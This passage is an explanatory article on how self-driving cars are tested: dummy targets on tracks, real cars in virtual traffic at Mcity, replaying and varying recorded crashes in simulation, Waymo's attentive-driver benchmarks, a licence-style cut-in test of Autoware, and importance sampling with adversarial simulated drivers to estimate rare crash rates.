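The Tesla passed all ten runs, five with each dummy. This result rules out only a failure probability above about 26 per cent, and only if the ten runs are treated as repeats of one situation. Liu and colleagues say they ran so few because of limited time and the capabilities of the platforms. Their licence-style test of another system in simulation had 723 cases, each run three times.

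### Staging odd situations with people

Developers can also use their own staff in place of dummies. Waymo described in 2015 how its track team took ideas from road testing and its members' commutes and tried to make them stranger and harder. In one test, people came out of a roadside portable toilet, slowly or in a sudden leap, while the team varied the car's position, distance and speed. Engineers then varied the scene in simulation, for example by making the pedestrian taller or changing the angle at which they entered traffic, and could produce hundreds or thousands of versions.

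Waymo said these tests were meant to prepare for rare events and to check the software on extreme versions of common ones. The toilet test seems closer to the second purpose, since apart from its strange details, it involves a pedestrian suddenly appearing beside the road.

A member of staff can hesitate, wave the car on or change their mind, unlike a dummy on a platform. But the team has to keep enough distance, or a low enough speed, that the person is safe even if the car does nothing. Tests with staff can therefore show whether a car reads a person's intentions from a distance, but testing the last second before a collision requires a dummy. As a result, no single test shows whether a car that misreads a person can still stop for them.

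Staff can stage some routine dangers without putting anybody at risk. For example, they can put a real sofa on a test track to reproduce one on a motorway. Staging a stopped school bus with its lights flashing takes only a bus, so Waymo could collect data from seven of them in an Austin parking lot.

### Real cars in virtual traffic

Mixed reality puts a real car on a track among other vehicles that exist only in a computer. IEEE Spectrum describes the system that the University of Michigan installed in June 2017 at Mcity, a 32-acre test track with about five lane-miles of road. Ten times a second, the test car broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading by radio. Roadside receivers pass the data to a traffic simulation, which moves a virtual copy of the car on a virtual copy of the track. The simulation sends the car messages about all the virtual vehicles, and the car's control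 software treats them as if its own sensors had found them. The traffic lights in the simulation change together with those on the track, so real and virtual cars obey the same signals.

Satellite positions and maps do not match exactly, so the real car sometimes appears off the virtual road, and this error needs correcting. When the real car stops, its measured position still drifts, so the software locks the virtual copy in place.

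The Michigan team first tried two situations. In one, a virtual train approached a mock rail crossing, and the car had to stop and wait. In the other, a virtual driver ran a red light. Red-light runners cause more than a quarter of deaths at American intersections, according to an American Automobile Association figure quoted in the article. The computer could precisely change the virtual driver's speed and timing between runs, and a mistake by the test car would do no damage.

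Later work at Mcity trained virtual vehicles to perform risky manoeuvres. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes testing real cars among these vehicles, both at Mcity and on a highway track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti. The university also planned to let outside researchers run such tests remotely. In the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, drove laps of Mcity in virtual traffic and had several kinds of virtual crash. In one, a virtual car coming from the west ran a red light as the Lincoln entered the intersection on green. The Lincoln slowed but still collided with it.

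Liu and colleagues can feed the virtual traffic to the car in two ways. They can send the decision-making software a list of objects with their exact positions, which skips the car's perception, or they can draw the virtual vehicles into its camera images. For simplicity, they used the list in their experiments with Autoware.

| | Dummy on a track | Virtual traffic sent as a list | Virtual traffic drawn into camera images |
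|---|---|---|---|
| Road, tyres and brakes | Real | Real | Real |
| Finding and classifying other road users | Tested | Skipped | Tested on altered images |
| Other road users' reactions to the car | None | Computer model | Computer model |
| Number of moving road users | Usually one | Many | Many |
| Result of a collision | Contact with a dummy | None | None |

The choice affects whether a test can reveal the failures that investigators have found. In a re-creation of the Tempe crash, a list that correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian and gave her exact speed would have hidden the trouble Uber's software had classifying her. The test could still have exposed the one-second pause, because that was part of the software's decision-making. A mixed-reality test that uses a list is therefore a good test of how the software makes decisions in traffic, but not of how well it recognises what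 is around it.

### Which everyday dangers testers can stage

A track can reproduce some of the standard examples of routine danger much better than others. The table includes the school bus and the hesitant pedestrian, which the rating tests leave out.

| Everyday danger | Best way to stage it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind a parked car | Dummy on a platform | The child's reactions |
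| Car ahead brakes hard | Dummy car | Very little, up to about 100 km/h |
| Stopped school bus | Real bus with its lights on | Moving children and impatient drivers |
| Object in the road | The object itself | Surrounding traffic |
| Driver runs a red light | Dummy car up to 60 km/h, virtual car above that | At higher speeds, the real look of the other car |
| Oncoming driver crosses the centre line | Virtual car | The real look of the other car |
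| Pedestrian hesitates at the kerb | Member of staff, at a safe distance | The last second before a collision |
| Heavy traffic or a crowd outside a school | Virtual traffic | Real people's behaviour and appearance |

The speed limits in the table come from Euro NCAP, which leaves some situations out of its regular physical tests because the moving platforms cannot manage them or because they might damage equipment or hurt staff. These include all head-on collisions and vehicles crossing at more than 60 km/h. For these, Euro NCAP accepts simulations in place of staged tests, or the manufacturer's own track data. It calls them "corner cases", but some are common dangers. It is not unusual for an oncoming driver to drift over the centre line, and on a 45 mph road a driver who runs a red light will often be going faster than 60 km/h.

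Testers can stage most of the other dangers in the table on a track, using a dummy or a parked bus, without putting anyone at serious risk. The worst gaps are in situations where several people respond to the car and to one another, such as a school street at drop-off time. These are also routine, but a track cannot reproduce them, both because they are too complex and because people could be injured.

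### Whether track tests already cover the common crashes

One could argue from this that developers need little simulation for routine dangers. The Euro NCAP track tests cover hitting a vehicle from behind, turning across oncoming traffic, crossing paths at a junction, and encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. These make up most of the main groups in NHTSA's crash typology. Testers could use the same kind of equipment to stage many of the 14 scenarios that Liu and colleagues chose, which cover most crashes in their operating domain. A car that fails any of these tests clearly isn't ready for the road, and testers can find this out in days.

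Passing the protocol's tests means much less, however. Crash statistics from human drivers are a poor guide to what a good self-driving car will get wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which an airbag deployed or somebody was hurt, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The test car is the one behind in all the protocol's rear-end tests, so they don't show whether it brakes needlessly and gets hit by the car following it. To test for that, a developer needs long stretches of ordinary driving or recordings of it.

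The number of runs is an even bigger limit. The protocol schedules 129 physical runs for each model of car, before any repeats, across 25 kinds of scenario if day and night count separately. Most scenarios get only five runs. If a car passed all 129, and they were all equally difficult, this would rule out only a failure probability above 2.3 per cent. That is a reasonable check on whether a car can brake for a pedestrian at all, which is what a rating for ordinary cars needs to show, but it cannot distinguish a car that fails once in 100 encounters from one that fails once in 100,000.

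More track time would not close that gap. If a crew managed a run every ten minutes for eight hours a day, 30,000 runs would take 625 working days, or about two and a half years, to test one version of one situation on one software release. The stricter standard of 1.25 million runs would take the same crew about a century. If the car behaved correctly, each run would also end in a hard stop, with a person inside unless the developer trusted the car enough to leave it empty.

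Euro NCAP deals with this by using its physical runs to check manufacturers' predictions, which may come from simulation. If only one of three standard runs matches the prediction, a manufacturer that supplied accepted simulation results keeps a third of the points for that part of the test, and one that simply stated what the car would do gets none. A developer of self-driving cars could similarly simulate thousands of versions of the child and the parked car, then stage a few dozen of them, chosen at random by somebody else, on a track to check the predictions.

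## Simulating known situations in many versions

A developer who wants thousands of versions of the child and the parked car usually starts with one real event. Suppose a test car records a man stepping out from behind a parked van, and the safety driver brakes in time. Engineers can turn that recording into a large set of tests in five steps:

1. They reconstruct the scene. The car's logs contain its own position and speed as well as its camera, lidar and radar data, and software uses these to work out where the man, the van and the other traffic were.
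2. They remove the recorded car and put a simulated one in its place, driven by the software they want to test.
3. They decide how the other road users behave. The man can walk exactly as he did, or a computer model can make him stop or step back when the car comes close.
4. They vary the scene, for example the man's walking speed, the distance at which he appears, or the length of the van that hides him.
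5. They score each run, usually by whether the car hit the man and how fast it was going.

The fourth step matters because one recording provides little information about similar versions of the same event. The table gives nine versions of the event for an imaginary car that starts to brake half a second after the man appears and then slows at 0.8 g.

| Car's speed | Man appears at 10 metres | At 15 metres | At 20 metres |
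|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 25 mph | Hits him at 17 mph | Stops | Stops |
| 30 mph | Hits him at 25 mph | Hits him at 16 mph | Stops |

If the recorded event was the middle version, the car passes the test. If the car reacted a quarter of a second later, it would hit him in six of the nine versions instead of three, including the middle one. The delay would not change the result in versions where the car stops easily or has no chance of stopping, so testers learn most from versions where it only just stops or only just fails to.

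In a closed-loop run, the software under test normally chooses the car's speed, so the moment the run starts affects what the test measures. A run that starts ten seconds before the man appears tests the software's caution as well as its reactions, because the software can slow down beside the van. A run that starts when he appears, with the speed already set, tests only its reactions.

### Replaying a log and letting others react

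The simplest choice in the third step is log replay, in which every other road user repeats the recorded movements whatever the tested car does. This takes little computation and requires no guesses about how people behave, but it becomes unrealistic once the tested car drives differently from the recorded one.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian does not mean to cross, takes over and resumes the earlier speed. Engineers then simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, and it slows down a lot. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so in the replay that vehicle hits the test car, though a real driver would probably have slowed too. Replay can also hide a collision. If a pedestrian stopped because he saw the test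 car braking, he will stop in every replay, even if the new software never brakes.

Waymo used both methods to estimate what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over. It first simulated its car for a few seconds after each takeover and checked whether the car's path overlapped anyone's recorded path. If the paths overlapped, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve in response to sudden danger, after a delay and within human limits.

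Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers. Over those miles and another 65,000 driverless ones, the cars had 18 actual contacts, including slight ones, and the simulations added 29. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so the drivers must have taken over more than 29,000 times, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

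The simulated contacts differed in type from the actual ones. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Of the 29 simulated contacts, only two were rear-end collisions, and 14 were collisions at an angle, which happen when vehicles turn or cross in front of each other. Five of the eight most serious events, those in which an airbag deployed or would have, happened only in simulation. Someone who looked only at the actual contacts would have concluded that the cars' main problem was other drivers hitting them from behind.

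These estimates depend on the models of other people. For simplicity, each modelled person responded to a given event in exactly one way, whereas a real driver's response could vary, for example if they were looking at the radio. Waymo ran the software that the car was using at the time, because newer versions had already benefited from the same events and their results would have been misleadingly good.

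### Simulating positions or sensor data

A simulation can send the driving software a list of objects with their exact positions, as some of the mixed-reality tests at Mcity do. This is quick and makes the scene easy to vary, but it doesn't test the part of the software that has to find the man.

To include that part, the simulation needs camera, lidar and radar data. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo got most of it at the time. Staff acted out a scene on a test track while a car recorded it, and the company then fed the recording to each new version of the software. The staff could keep a safe distance from each other because engineers could later change the positions or speeds to turn the scene into an emergency. Waymo generated the sensor data entirely by computer for scenes that were too fast to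 stage or needed something the track lacked, such as a light-rail train.

The simulation also has to reproduce delays. Software in a data centre can finish its calculations before the next sensor reading arrives, and the simulated car would then react sooner than a real one. Waymo therefore makes each part of the software take as long as it does in its slowest 5 per cent of runs on the road. This precaution is worthwhile, given how much a quarter of a second changes the figures in the table above.

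But recorded images show the street only from the recording car's position. If the tested car swerves two metres to the left, it needs images that no camera took. One solution is to build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recording and render it from the new position. NVIDIA's AlpaSim, an open-source simulator for researchers, works this way. Waymo points out that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because parts of the scene are missing. The method should therefore be able to handle a swerve around the man, but it may fail if the car turns into a side street.

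The Waymo World Model generates the missing views instead. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

- Driving inputs send the simulated car along a new route. This lets Waymo ask, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead in a situation where it gave way.
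- Changes to the layout move other road users, alter the road or change the traffic lights.
- Written instructions change the time of day or the weather, or create a whole scene.

With these controls, an engineer could put a second van in front of the first and run the scene again at dusk in the rain. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data from the position of Waymo's sensors, so the original event doesn't have to be recorded by a Waymo.

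The drawback is that the model generates whatever the recording does not contain. If the simulated car fails to detect a generated pedestrian, the fault may lie in the car's software or in the image. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Waymo gave no benchmark results or independent evaluation when it announced the model. The demonstrations therefore show that the model is flexible, but not how far engineers can trust its test results.

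### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Simulation can also start from crashes that did not involve the company's own cars. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues studied the fatal crashes of 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo then ran its service. Of the 107 crashes, 72 had usable records and met the study's criteria. An outside engineering firm, which did not know that its client was Waymo, reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other records.

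If the original driver in a crash was going 20 mph over the limit, a simulated replacement that keeps to the limit reaches the junction later and may miss the crash by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore timed the Waymo's approach so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They started each run with the other party outside the range of the Waymo's sensors, so that the Waymo had settled into its normal driving before it met the danger. They had the other party take no action to avoid the collision, which made the test harder. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

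In 52 simulated cases, Waymo's software took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and it avoided the crash in all of them. This mostly confirms that the software does not run red lights or drift off the road.

In the other 39 cases, the Waymo replaced the person who had to respond. It avoided 32 crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three were unchanged because another vehicle hit it from behind. The Waymo avoided all ten crashes in which a pedestrian had caused the conflict. Nine of those pedestrians were crossing away from a crosswalk or against the traffic, and the tenth was jogging along a 45 mph road.

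In 20 of the 32 crashes that the Waymo avoided as responder, it never had to brake or swerve hard. Ordinary careful driving before the emergency therefore prevented more of these crashes than quick reactions did. Scanlon and colleagues could measure this because their simulations started early enough to include that driving.

The study has several weaknesses. Waymo tested its own software, and some of the original drivers had been drinking. Each crash was reconstructed only once, without varying the uncertain details. The records of the left-turn crashes generally did not show the surrounding traffic, so nobody knows whether other vehicles had blocked the view. If the pedestrian records had the same gap, some of those ten people may have stepped out from behind a vehicle that was missing from the simulation.

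### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Beating drivers who crashed is a low standard, so Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "Non-Impaired, with Eyes ON the conflict". The modeled driver brakes or swerves after a delay that depends on how suddenly the danger develops. The delay is based on recordings of people who were watching the road. No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away.

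In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied the model to the 16 Chandler cases in which the Waymo had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The Waymo avoided 12 of the crashes and the attentive driver 10. The Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and the attentive driver by 84 per cent.

A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, although the Waymo also had the lower injury risk in all 16. The comparison also leaves out, by design, how the attentive driver would have approached the conflict. That driver starts the conflict at the Waymo's speed and position, so it benefits from the Waymo's caution and inherits any lack of it. In the Santa Monica collision, the attentive driver would have started at 17 mph, so the comparison could not have shown whether a careful person would have been going slower.

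Waymo uses the same benchmark on a much larger scale to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. Before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its collision-avoidance test had over 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo wants the results within several weeks, but a track crew doing one run every ten minutes would need about nine months to run each scenario once.

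Many of the scenarios came from Waymo's earlier service in the Phoenix suburbs and included pedestrians appearing from behind parked vehicles and drivers running red lights. The company then compared driving data from the old and new areas to see which scenarios were missing. Its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and groups of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Engineers added scenes such as a person breaking out of a crowd, a scooter rider leaving a crosswalk and a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry.

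To pass, the software must do at least as well as the attentive driver in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, in all vehicle scenarios combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Kusano and colleagues count both collisions and serious-injury events, which are collisions where the estimated chance of serious injury exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 1.5 per cent for a child on foot and 10 per cent for an adult. Waymo gives the attentive driver a faster response time in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, so the standard there is stricter.

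Waymo simulates the attentive driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three results, which a real person could not do. But the software is judged on the group of scenarios as a whole, so it can hit a pedestrian whom the attentive driver would have missed and still pass if it does better elsewhere. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the standard, but they did not publish the scores.

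A further problem is that the benchmark changes with the car's behavior, so it cannot reliably show whether a new release is worse. One new release braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than the previous one, which had braked lightly and passed close to them. The new release had more simulated collisions in one pedestrian group. But the change also affected when the attentive driver began to react, so compared with that driver the release was only one collision worse, and Waymo accepted it. That may well have been the right decision, since passing close to pedestrians is not a good habit.

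The test would not have caught the school-bus fault, because it counts collisions and a car can pass a stopped bus without hitting anybody. Waymo also selects scenarios that are neither too easy nor impossible for the attentive driver, and stopping for a school bus is very easy. The company relies on other methods to find such errors, including replaying past driving with new software.

### A virtual driver that chooses what to do

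In June, Waymo (2026) announced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a more detailed reference model it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also predicts which manoeuvre the person would choose while still uncertain about what the other road user will do.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can simulate a human driver avoiding a collision. At each moment the program estimates where the other car is and generates many possible paths for it. It assumes that the other driver will follow the rules, and drops that assumption if the driver breaks one. It then measures how badly its current plan fits these paths and adds the result to a running total, which represents the simulated driver's surprise. When the total reaches a threshold,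 the program compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

In one run, the simulated driver follows another car at 15 metres per second (34 mph) with a gap of a second and a half. The car ahead brakes hard. The program takes 0.6 seconds to register the braking and another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react. The driver's foot then takes 0.2 seconds to move to the brake pedal, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. If the gap is shorter and the speed higher, the driver usually steers as well.

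Schumann and colleagues compared the program with people in three situations. They set its parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two of them, one where a car ahead brakes and one where an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. The same settings also closely reproduced human behaviour in the third, where a car turns right into the driver's path. When the oncoming car came straight at them, most of the roughly 20 people in a driving simulator crashed, and the program crashed in 82 per cent of its runs.

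That match is good evidence that the program imitates people. It also makes the program a doubtful safety standard, since a robotaxi that crashed in 60 per cent of such encounters would do better. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent" driver, a description that fits the first and third situations better than the second. When the researchers had the program evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in only 52 per cent of the runs, so a developer can raise the standard by changing one setting.

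None of the three situations includes a pedestrian. Waymo says that ReD can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Such a model could be used to estimate how fast a careful driver would pass a queue of cars outside a school, which NIEON cannot do. The published tests all begin with another vehicle's sudden move, so they do not show how well ReD models this kind of anticipation.

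### A licence test for cut-ins

Outside testers do not have Waymo's recordings or scenario library. The Michigan team led by Henry Liu instead used public data to build a test modelled on a driving licence exam. The test treats the car as a black box and uses the 14 scenarios that cover most crashes in the team's operating domain. In one of them, the cut-in, a car in the next lane moves in front of the tested car.

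Liu and colleagues describe each cut-in by two variables, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They found 11,701 cut-ins in a public collection of driving recordings, which showed them which combinations occur in real traffic. For each combination they calculated how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision. If the other car holds its speed and the tested car reacts at once, the required braking is

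a = v² / (2d),

where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead and is 5 metres per second (11 mph) slower, the tested car must brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. At twice the closing speed, it must brake four times as hard. With a delay of half a second, the braking rises to about 1.7 in the first case and to 10 in the second, which is more than a dry road normally allows.

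The team then compared the required braking with how hard people had braked in the recorded cut-ins, and sorted the combinations into five levels.

| Risk level | Braking needed, compared with recorded drivers | In the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Within the gentlest 20 per cent | No |
| Low | Within the next 70 per cent | Yes |
| Medium | Within the next 9 per cent | Yes |
| High | Within the hardest 1 per cent | Yes |
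| Infeasible | Harder than anyone braked | No |

They divided the three middle levels into a grid, with smaller cells where the risk was higher, and took the centre of each cell as a test case, which gave 46 cut-ins. Each case runs three times, because the software and the simulator do not behave identically every time. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the scenario.

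Liu and colleagues tried the test on Autoware, the open-source self-driving system. It avoided a collision in 32 of the 46 cut-ins and so failed the scenario. Across all 14 scenarios, it passed 499 of 723 cases. It passed every case in six scenarios and failed at least one in each of the other eight. The abstract and the full results give six passed scenarios, but the introduction gives eight, so Liu and colleagues appear to have swapped the two numbers there.

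Autoware passed all 50 cases in which a pedestrian crossed at a crosswalk, but only seven of the 33 in which one crossed elsewhere. In one of the easier cases, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away. The software did not brake until the car was very close, and then at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of what a dry road allows. The simulation had supplied the pedestrian's exact position, so a failure to detect the pedestrian was not the cause. Uber's software had a similar weakness with pedestrians outside crosswalks in Tempe.

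Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues say that it may not match commercial systems like Waymo's, so its failures are weak evidence about robotaxis. But they show that systematically varying a short list of common situations can reveal serious faults in software that handles the standard version of each perfectly.

Passing would have been weaker evidence, because a car that got through all 138 cut-in runs without a collision could still fail about 2 per cent of the time on cases of that difficulty. The other vehicles keep a constant speed whatever the tested car does, so that testers can repeat the cases on a track, but this means the test cannot show how a car copes with a driver who changes his mind. The team deliberately chose more of the hard cases, so the share that a car fails is not a crash rate. Estimating a crash rate requires simulated traffic, which Liu and colleagues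 use in a separate test.

### Situations missing from the library

All these methods begin with a situation that somebody has recorded or imagined. Kusano and colleagues give a rare measurement of how much this leaves out. They reviewed 419 road-testing events in which the safety driver had taken over, the simulation had then shown a collision, and another road user had started the conflict. The existing library did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent), although Waymo had been testing on roads for over ten years and had already adapted the library to the new cities.

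In 46 of the 106 missing events, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the library did not include. These were new versions of a very common event, which supports the idea that the long tail consists largely of ordinary things in unfamiliar arrangements. It also suggests that engineers are better at listing kinds of danger than at predicting the details of each kind.

A larger library would help only up to a point. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of every object would make their library hundreds to thousands of times larger, or millions of scenarios, even before they varied the speeds more finely. Instead, they spread their scenarios over as many kinds of danger as possible and test separately whether the car recognises objects that look different.

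A program can also search for the versions in which the tested car does worst. This can reveal failures that nobody had thought of, but each software release is then tested on different versions, so engineers cannot easily tell whether it is better than the last one. Waymo keeps the library fixed so that it can compare releases, and uses other simulations to look for surprises.

The Waymo World Model can generate a street that no Waymo has ever driven, but if engineers decide what to request, it will show a strangely behaving parked car only when one of them thinks of it. Road testing found the 106 missing events because nobody had to think of them first. Waymo added scenarios to cover them, but Kusano and colleagues do not say what share of later events was new. That share would show whether the library was nearly complete or still lacked many events.

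## Simulated traffic in which danger is made frequent

A scenario library tests only the situations engineers put into it, but in simulated traffic, situations arise much as they do on the road. Engineers fill a virtual town or highway with vehicles that behave like human drivers and add one controlled by the software under test. If the traffic is realistic, the crash rate per simulated mile is an estimate of the rate on real roads.

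The curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described is a problem in simulation too, because realistic traffic is mostly uneventful. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated 2,000 kilometres (1,240 miles) of ordinary highway driving for each of two self-driving cars, and neither crashed. To measure the safer car's crash rate to within 30 per cent, they needed 35 million simulated miles. This took 500 processor cores about 65 hours, and a developer would have to repeat it for every software release. The cars in that study did not have to interpret camera images. O'Kelly and colleagues found that runs with images took about 15 times as long in their simulator, which would turn 65 hours into about 40 days.

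### Weighting the runs

Importance sampling avoids most of this waste by making dangerous events more frequent and giving each one less weight. Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously in one simulated run out of 10,000, and that the tested car crashes in one out of 20 such cut-ins. Its crash rate from cut-ins is then 1 in 200,000 runs. If the tester changes the simulated drivers so that the cut-in happens in one run out of 10, runs with a cut-in become 1,000 times as common, so each counts as a thousandth of a run.

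| In 10,000 runs | Ordinary traffic | Cut-ins made frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cut-ins | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.05 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Estimated crash rate | Usually zero | About 1 in 200,000 |

Runs without a cut-in are now slightly too rare (90 per cent of runs instead of 99.99 per cent), so each counts as 1.11 runs. With 50 crashes, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 per cent. Ordinary traffic would take 10 million runs to produce 50 crashes.

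The general formula is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of runs and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's events in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered traffic. For a run with a cut-in, the ratio is 0.0001/0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. In the altered traffic, a run x comes up with probability q(x) and, if it ends in a crash, adds P(x)/q(x) to the sum. Its average contribution is q(x) × P(x)/q(x) = P(x), the same as in ordinary traffic. Since q cancels out, the tester can choose the altered traffic that gives the least noise, as long as q is above zero for every run that could end in a crash, because a run that never comes up cannot be counted.

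### Overlooked dangers and crowded roads

An estimate can be right on average and still be wrong almost every time. Suppose that pedestrians also step out in the same traffic, once in 50,000 runs, and that the car hits half of them. This adds one crash per 100,000 runs and raises the true crash rate to 3 in 200,000. But the tester did not think of pedestrians and left them at their natural frequency.

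In 10,000 runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the car hits no pedestrian. The tester then reports about 1 in 200,000, a third of the true rate, with a misleadingly small error margin. In most of the other cases the car hits one pedestrian, that crash counts as 1.11 crashes, and the estimate is more than seven times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester normally runs the experiment only once.

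Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that the usual checks can miss this error. In their example, a quantity follows a bell curve and is dangerous when it is more than 4 standard deviations above the average or more than 3 below it. If the tester samples heavily around only the upper limit, the estimate will almost certainly be about a fortieth of the true probability. The checks miss the error because the samples agree well with one another.

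Their remedy is to train a program to recognise dangerous conditions, make it err towards calling safe conditions dangerous, and report an upper limit on the probability. The guarantee depends on the assumption that anything more extreme than a dangerous case is also dangerous. This is sensible for a pedestrian who steps out closer to the car, but less so for a software bug, which may appear at one distance and vanish at a shorter one.

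Importance sampling also becomes unreliable when the tester alters the behaviour of many road users at once, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor for every altered manoeuvre. If 20 vehicles each make an altered choice every second for a minute, the weight has 1,200 factors. Suppose each factor is either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability. The average weight is still 1, but the average of the squared weight, which determines the noise, grows by 4 per cent with each factor. It is about 1.5 after 10 factors and about 3 × 10²⁰ after 1,200. Nearly every run then has a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few runs with enormous weights that will probably never occur in the test.

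Feng and colleagues got around this by altering very few manoeuvres and leaving the rest of the traffic alone. They argue that this loses little because most crashes involve few vehicles for a short time. About 91.5 per cent of US road deaths in 2018 were in crashes with one or two vehicles.

### Ordinary traffic with an occasional attacker

The ordinary traffic in the 2021 study came from two University of Michigan projects that had recorded people driving instrumented cars. Feng and colleagues kept the dry, daylight highway driving at 45 to 89 mph, which included about 14,000 lane changes. Each second, every simulated vehicle makes one of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 rates of braking or acceleration. The probability of each manoeuvre matches how often the recorded drivers made it at similar speeds and distances.

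The attacks are added to this traffic second by second:

1. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make, the program multiplies its probability in ordinary traffic by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The result is the manoeuvre's criticality.
2. The program adds up the criticalities for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total. If no manoeuvre could lead to a crash, everybody drives normally.
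3. The selected vehicle draws its manoeuvre from a mixture of the ordinary probabilities and the criticalities. All the others drive normally.
4. The program records the ratio of the manoeuvre's ordinary probability to its altered one and multiplies it into the weight of the run.

A cut-in with an ordinary probability of 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 20 chance of causing a crash has a criticality of 1 in 200,000, the product of the two. Hard braking with an ordinary probability of 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash has a criticality of 1 in a million, so the attacker cuts in about five times as often as it brakes. A manoeuvre that no driver in the recordings made has a criticality of zero, even if it would certainly cause a crash. Including the ordinary probabilities in the mixture keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, as an unbiased estimate requires.

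The program changed about six manoeuvres per mile, less than 2 per cent of those that nearby vehicles made. One of the two tested cars followed standard formulas for keeping its distance and changing lanes. The other had learned to drive by trial and error in simulation.

| | Car using formulas | Car trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Miles needed in ordinary traffic | 10.9 million | 35 million |
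| Miles needed with attacks | 21,700 | 5,800 |
| Reduction | About 500 times | About 6,000 times |

In simulated traffic with attacks, the trained car crashed in 4.6 per cent of its 400-metre runs. After weighting, the rates for all five types of crash agreed with those from ordinary traffic, as expected from the theory.

The weak point is the crash probability in step 1. Testers cannot see how the car they are testing makes decisions, so the program estimates this probability using a simple model of a self-driving car. If the real car has a fault that the model lacks, the program won't deliberately create the situations that expose it, and the fault will appear about as rarely as in ordinary traffic, like the pedestrians in the earlier example. Feng and colleagues suggest basing the model on tests of earlier versions of the car, which should help more with old faults than with new ones.

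Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when and how to attack (*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Nature, 2023). They trained it to make the final estimate as precise as possible, rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. They used only the moments relevant to safety for training, as Liu and Feng had suggested.

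The reported speed-ups over ordinary simulated traffic are 2,000 and 100,000 times. Mcity puts the reduction in test miles at 99.99 per cent, or 10,000 times, but the figure in its headline is 1,000 times. The speed-up depends on the tested car as well as the method, which helps explain the range. In 2021 it was 12 times larger for the car that crashed less often.

Feng, Sun and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware against the attackers, in the mixed-reality track tests at Mcity and Ypsilanti. Cutting the required test miles by a factor of 10,000 would make track testing practical for rare crashes. The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths would become 27,500, which one car driving day and night at 25 mph could cover in under seven weeks. This is only an illustration, because the Michigan team estimated rates of crashes and near misses, not deaths.

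### Autoware's crash rate

In 2025, alongside their licence-style test of 14 scenarios, Liu and colleagues used attacking traffic to estimate how often Autoware crashes. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a virtual copy of Mcity with a main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The starting positions and behaviour of the other vehicles varied at random, and a lap ended early if Autoware crashed. The test took 936 hours on rented servers.

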